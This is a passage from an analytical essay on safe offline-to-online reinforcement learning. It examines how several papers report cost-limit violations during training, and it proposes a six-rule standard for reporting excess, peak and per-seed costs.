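*Failure-Aware RL* comes closest to reporting harm during training. Li and colleagues (a different group from GOLD's) counted every episode with a failure over a million online steps in simulation. Their method had 951 such episodes in a task that involved pushing a puck within a boundary (about one per 1,050 steps) and 3,393 in one that involved pushing a fragile object around a wall (about one per 295 steps). Averaged over four tasks, the method reduced failures by 43.6% compared with the same learning algorithm without recovery.

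These totals do not show whether the failures came early or late, and they leave out failures before online learning began. To train their failure predictor, Li and colleagues ran the offline policy with added noise in simulation and kept the episodes that failed. For the real robot, an operator spent 10 to 20 minutes per task deliberately steering it into failures. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same offline policy with three established constrained algorithms, but reported only the reward. Those algorithms got much less reward, and may well have failed less often.

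### Marvel between its checkpoints

Chen and colleagues first report Marvel's online cost after about 300 episodes on BallCircle and about 2,400 on HalfCheetah. By then, much of the learning is over. On BallCircle and CarCircle, they report near-optimal performance after only 20 rounds, or about 60 episodes, so the first cost reported on these tasks probably comes from a policy that has already made the move from logged data to online learning.

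They acknowledge that online learning may begin with a cost spike and refer to their learning curves, but they give no figure for its height or duration. The table lists only a cost of 11 before online learning and 19.2 after 300 episodes. If each step costs at most 1, a BallCircle episode can exceed the limit of 20 by up to 180, so the total excess over those 300 episodes could be anywhere from zero to about 54,000. The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, since Marvel recovers quickly. But even a spike to 100 that lasted only the first 20 rounds would add 4,800.

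The learning curves also omit step 0, on the grounds that every method starts from the same offline policy. That policy had a cost of 72 on CarRun and 39 on AntCircle, both above the limit of 20. If the first round on CarRun uses the offline policy, its three episodes exceed the limit by a total of about 156 before any online update.

A violation inherited from the offline policy is not evidence against the online method, because neither better critics nor a better multiplier can prevent it. The engineer would have to test the offline policy first and refuse to run it if it violates the constraint. When a curve starts after step 0, it is hard to tell which violations the agent inherited and which it added while learning. COX-Q's counts of unsafe driving events are also missing data at the start.

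The CarRun experiment that started from a BEAR-Lag policy shows most clearly why final cost is not enough to judge safety. Marvel's cost rose from 17 to 60.0 at the first checkpoint, then fell to 19.2 by the end. A plain warm start had a cost of 38.1 at the first checkpoint and 50.1 at the end, so it looks safer than Marvel early on but much less safe by the end.

Linear interpolation between Marvel's three figures gives an average cost of about 39 over 1,500 episodes and a total excess over the limit of about 29,000. The actual costs could have been much lower or higher. A reader who saw only the 17 and the 19.2 would have no reason to suspect a violation.

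Chen and colleagues also don't make it entirely clear which cost Marvel's controller is meant to hold at 20. They define it as the discounted episode cost in one place and as the undiscounted total in another. The costs in their table must be undiscounted, because several exceed 100, the maximum discounted cost when γ = 0.99 and the cost per step is at most 1. The controller probably uses the undiscounted total too. If it held the discounted cost at 20, a policy with steady costs on BallCircle would have a total of about 46, well above the reported 19.8.

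### Reward earned for the harm done

The paper's best evidence about harm during training is an appendix plot of the highest reward each method has reached so far against the total cost it has incurred so far. Because that total can't fall, an early spike in cost still counts even if the method is more cautious later. Marvel needed the least cumulative cost to reach a given reward.

This result deserves more weight than the final costs. An engineer who would otherwise train from scratch, and who plans to stop once the reward is good enough, would probably incur less total cost with Marvel, even with a spike at the start.

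The plot is less useful when the limit marks a real threshold, because it doesn't show how many episodes produced the cumulative cost. A cumulative cost of 2,000 could come from 100 episodes exactly at the limit of 20 or from 20 episodes at five times the limit.

The best reward in a run can also come from an unsafe policy. On BallRun, SAC-Lag trained from scratch had a reward of 1,055.9 and a cost of 75.4 after 100 rounds, but it ended with a safe policy that had a reward of 315.2 and a cost of 5.6. Its best reward would still be at least 1,055.9. Counting only rewards from policies within the cost limit would fix this.

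### What an average can hide

Marvel's final cost of 19.8 on BallCircle is a mean over five random seeds, each of which is a separate training run. The mean would also be 19.8 if the five final costs were 5, 10, 15, 29 and 40, and two of the five policies would then break the limit. Chen and colleagues' main table gives no measure of spread that would rule this out. The spread matters because an engineer would deploy only one of the policies.

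Individual episodes also vary in cost. Suppose all five policies had an expected cost of exactly 19.8, and their episode costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. About 49% of episodes would exceed 20. Over 1,500 episodes, the excess cost would total about 4,600, but every policy would satisfy a limit on expected cost. Cao and colleagues raise a related concern that FOSP may occasionally exceed its constraint if a few episodes have much higher costs than the rest.

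Averaging learning curves over seeds flattens spikes that happen at different times. If five runs with a normal cost of 15 each spike to 180 for ten rounds, and no two spikes overlap, the averaged curve reaches only 48 because the other four runs are at 15 during each spike. A reader would see a long, moderate violation that none of the five agents had. Averaging distorts excess cost less than peak cost. The averaged curve gives an excess cost of 4,200 per run, compared with a true figure of 4,800.

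Smoothing a cost curve over time can hide a violation. If the limit is 20 and cost is 15 in every round except one at 100, a moving average over 20 rounds peaks at 19.25. The smoothed curve never crosses the limit, although cost in that one round was five times the limit.

### When the simulator changes the cost

The meaning of a cost limit depends on how the cost is defined. With ReDMan's original cost of 0 or 1 per step, RBGA's limit of 30 would let the robotic hand be unsafe for 30 of an episode's 75 steps. Yu and colleagues say their continuous cost preserves each task's definition of safety.

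But under the continuous cost, the limit of 30 no longer corresponds to a fixed number of unsafe steps. If a joint slightly outside its permitted range added 0.4 per step, for example, the hand could be unsafe throughout the episode and still finish exactly at the limit. The paper does not give the formula for the continuous cost, so readers can't work out the number of unsafe steps from the curves. Training on a continuous signal is reasonable, but the paper could have reported the original cost as well.

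Simulated traffic can make the measured cost too high or too low. In GOLD's driving task, the recorded cars do not respond to the agent. The cost can be too high because these cars don't brake to avoid collisions that a human driver would have prevented, and too low because they don't swerve into another lane when the agent cuts them off.

The unit used to count violations matters on real robots too. Li and colleagues compare the number of failing state–action pairs in 50 training episodes on a robot arm, so one long contact can count many times. For FOSP's robot arm, Cao and colleagues report the share of tests with a collision, so a light touch counts as much as a long push.

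### When only the final policy matters

Reporting only final cost is reasonable when all the learning takes place in simulation and the policy stays fixed afterwards, because a simulated collision injures nobody and people use only the finished policy. Yu and colleagues' cube-grasping demonstration on a real hand is such a case. The violations during training were harmless, so the remaining question was how safely the finished policy behaves on the real hand.

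However, this defence weakens the case for the methods. Chen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both justify offline training by the cost and risk of learning through interaction. If violations are harmless because the environment is a simulator, extra steps are usually easy to run as well, and training from scratch for longer becomes a serious alternative. Chen and colleagues note that a public software library trains SAC-Lag on BallCircle for 1.5 million steps, compared with their own 120,000, and gets higher performance. A warm start would then save computing time, which is useful but has little to do with safety.

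The defence fails when the agent will learn on real equipment, as in the FOSP and *Failure-Aware RL* experiments with robot arms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction to the field, warns that offline-to-online learning is "not a loophole around safety". It argues that once a policy starts to collect new data, the system has to meet the safety requirements of any online controller. Simulated violations then forecast real ones. The forecast may be poor, but an engineer deciding whether a robot needs padding, a supervisor or an emergency stop will learn more from a simulated peak cost than from a final average.

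### A reporting standard

Most of the missing figures would require no extra interaction. SAC-Lag already uses the cost of new episodes to update its multiplier, so researchers only have to save those costs and publish them. A paper on constrained offline-to-online learning could follow six rules:

1. State the cost limit, the episode length and whether costs are discounted. If the agent trained on a modified cost, report the original cost as well.
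2. Test the frozen offline policy before the first update and show its cost as step 0.
3. Count every online episode from the first one, including those that only fill the replay buffer. Use the cost of the actions the agent actually took, whether the guide or the new policy chose them.
4. Choose a handover window in advance, such as the first 300 episodes, and use it for every method. Report excess cost, peak cost and total cost for that window and for the whole run, together with the reward earned over the same episodes.
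5. Calculate these figures for each seed before averaging, without smoothing, and give the worst seed as well as the mean.
6. Test the final policy separately, and report its average cost and the share of test episodes that exceeded the limit.
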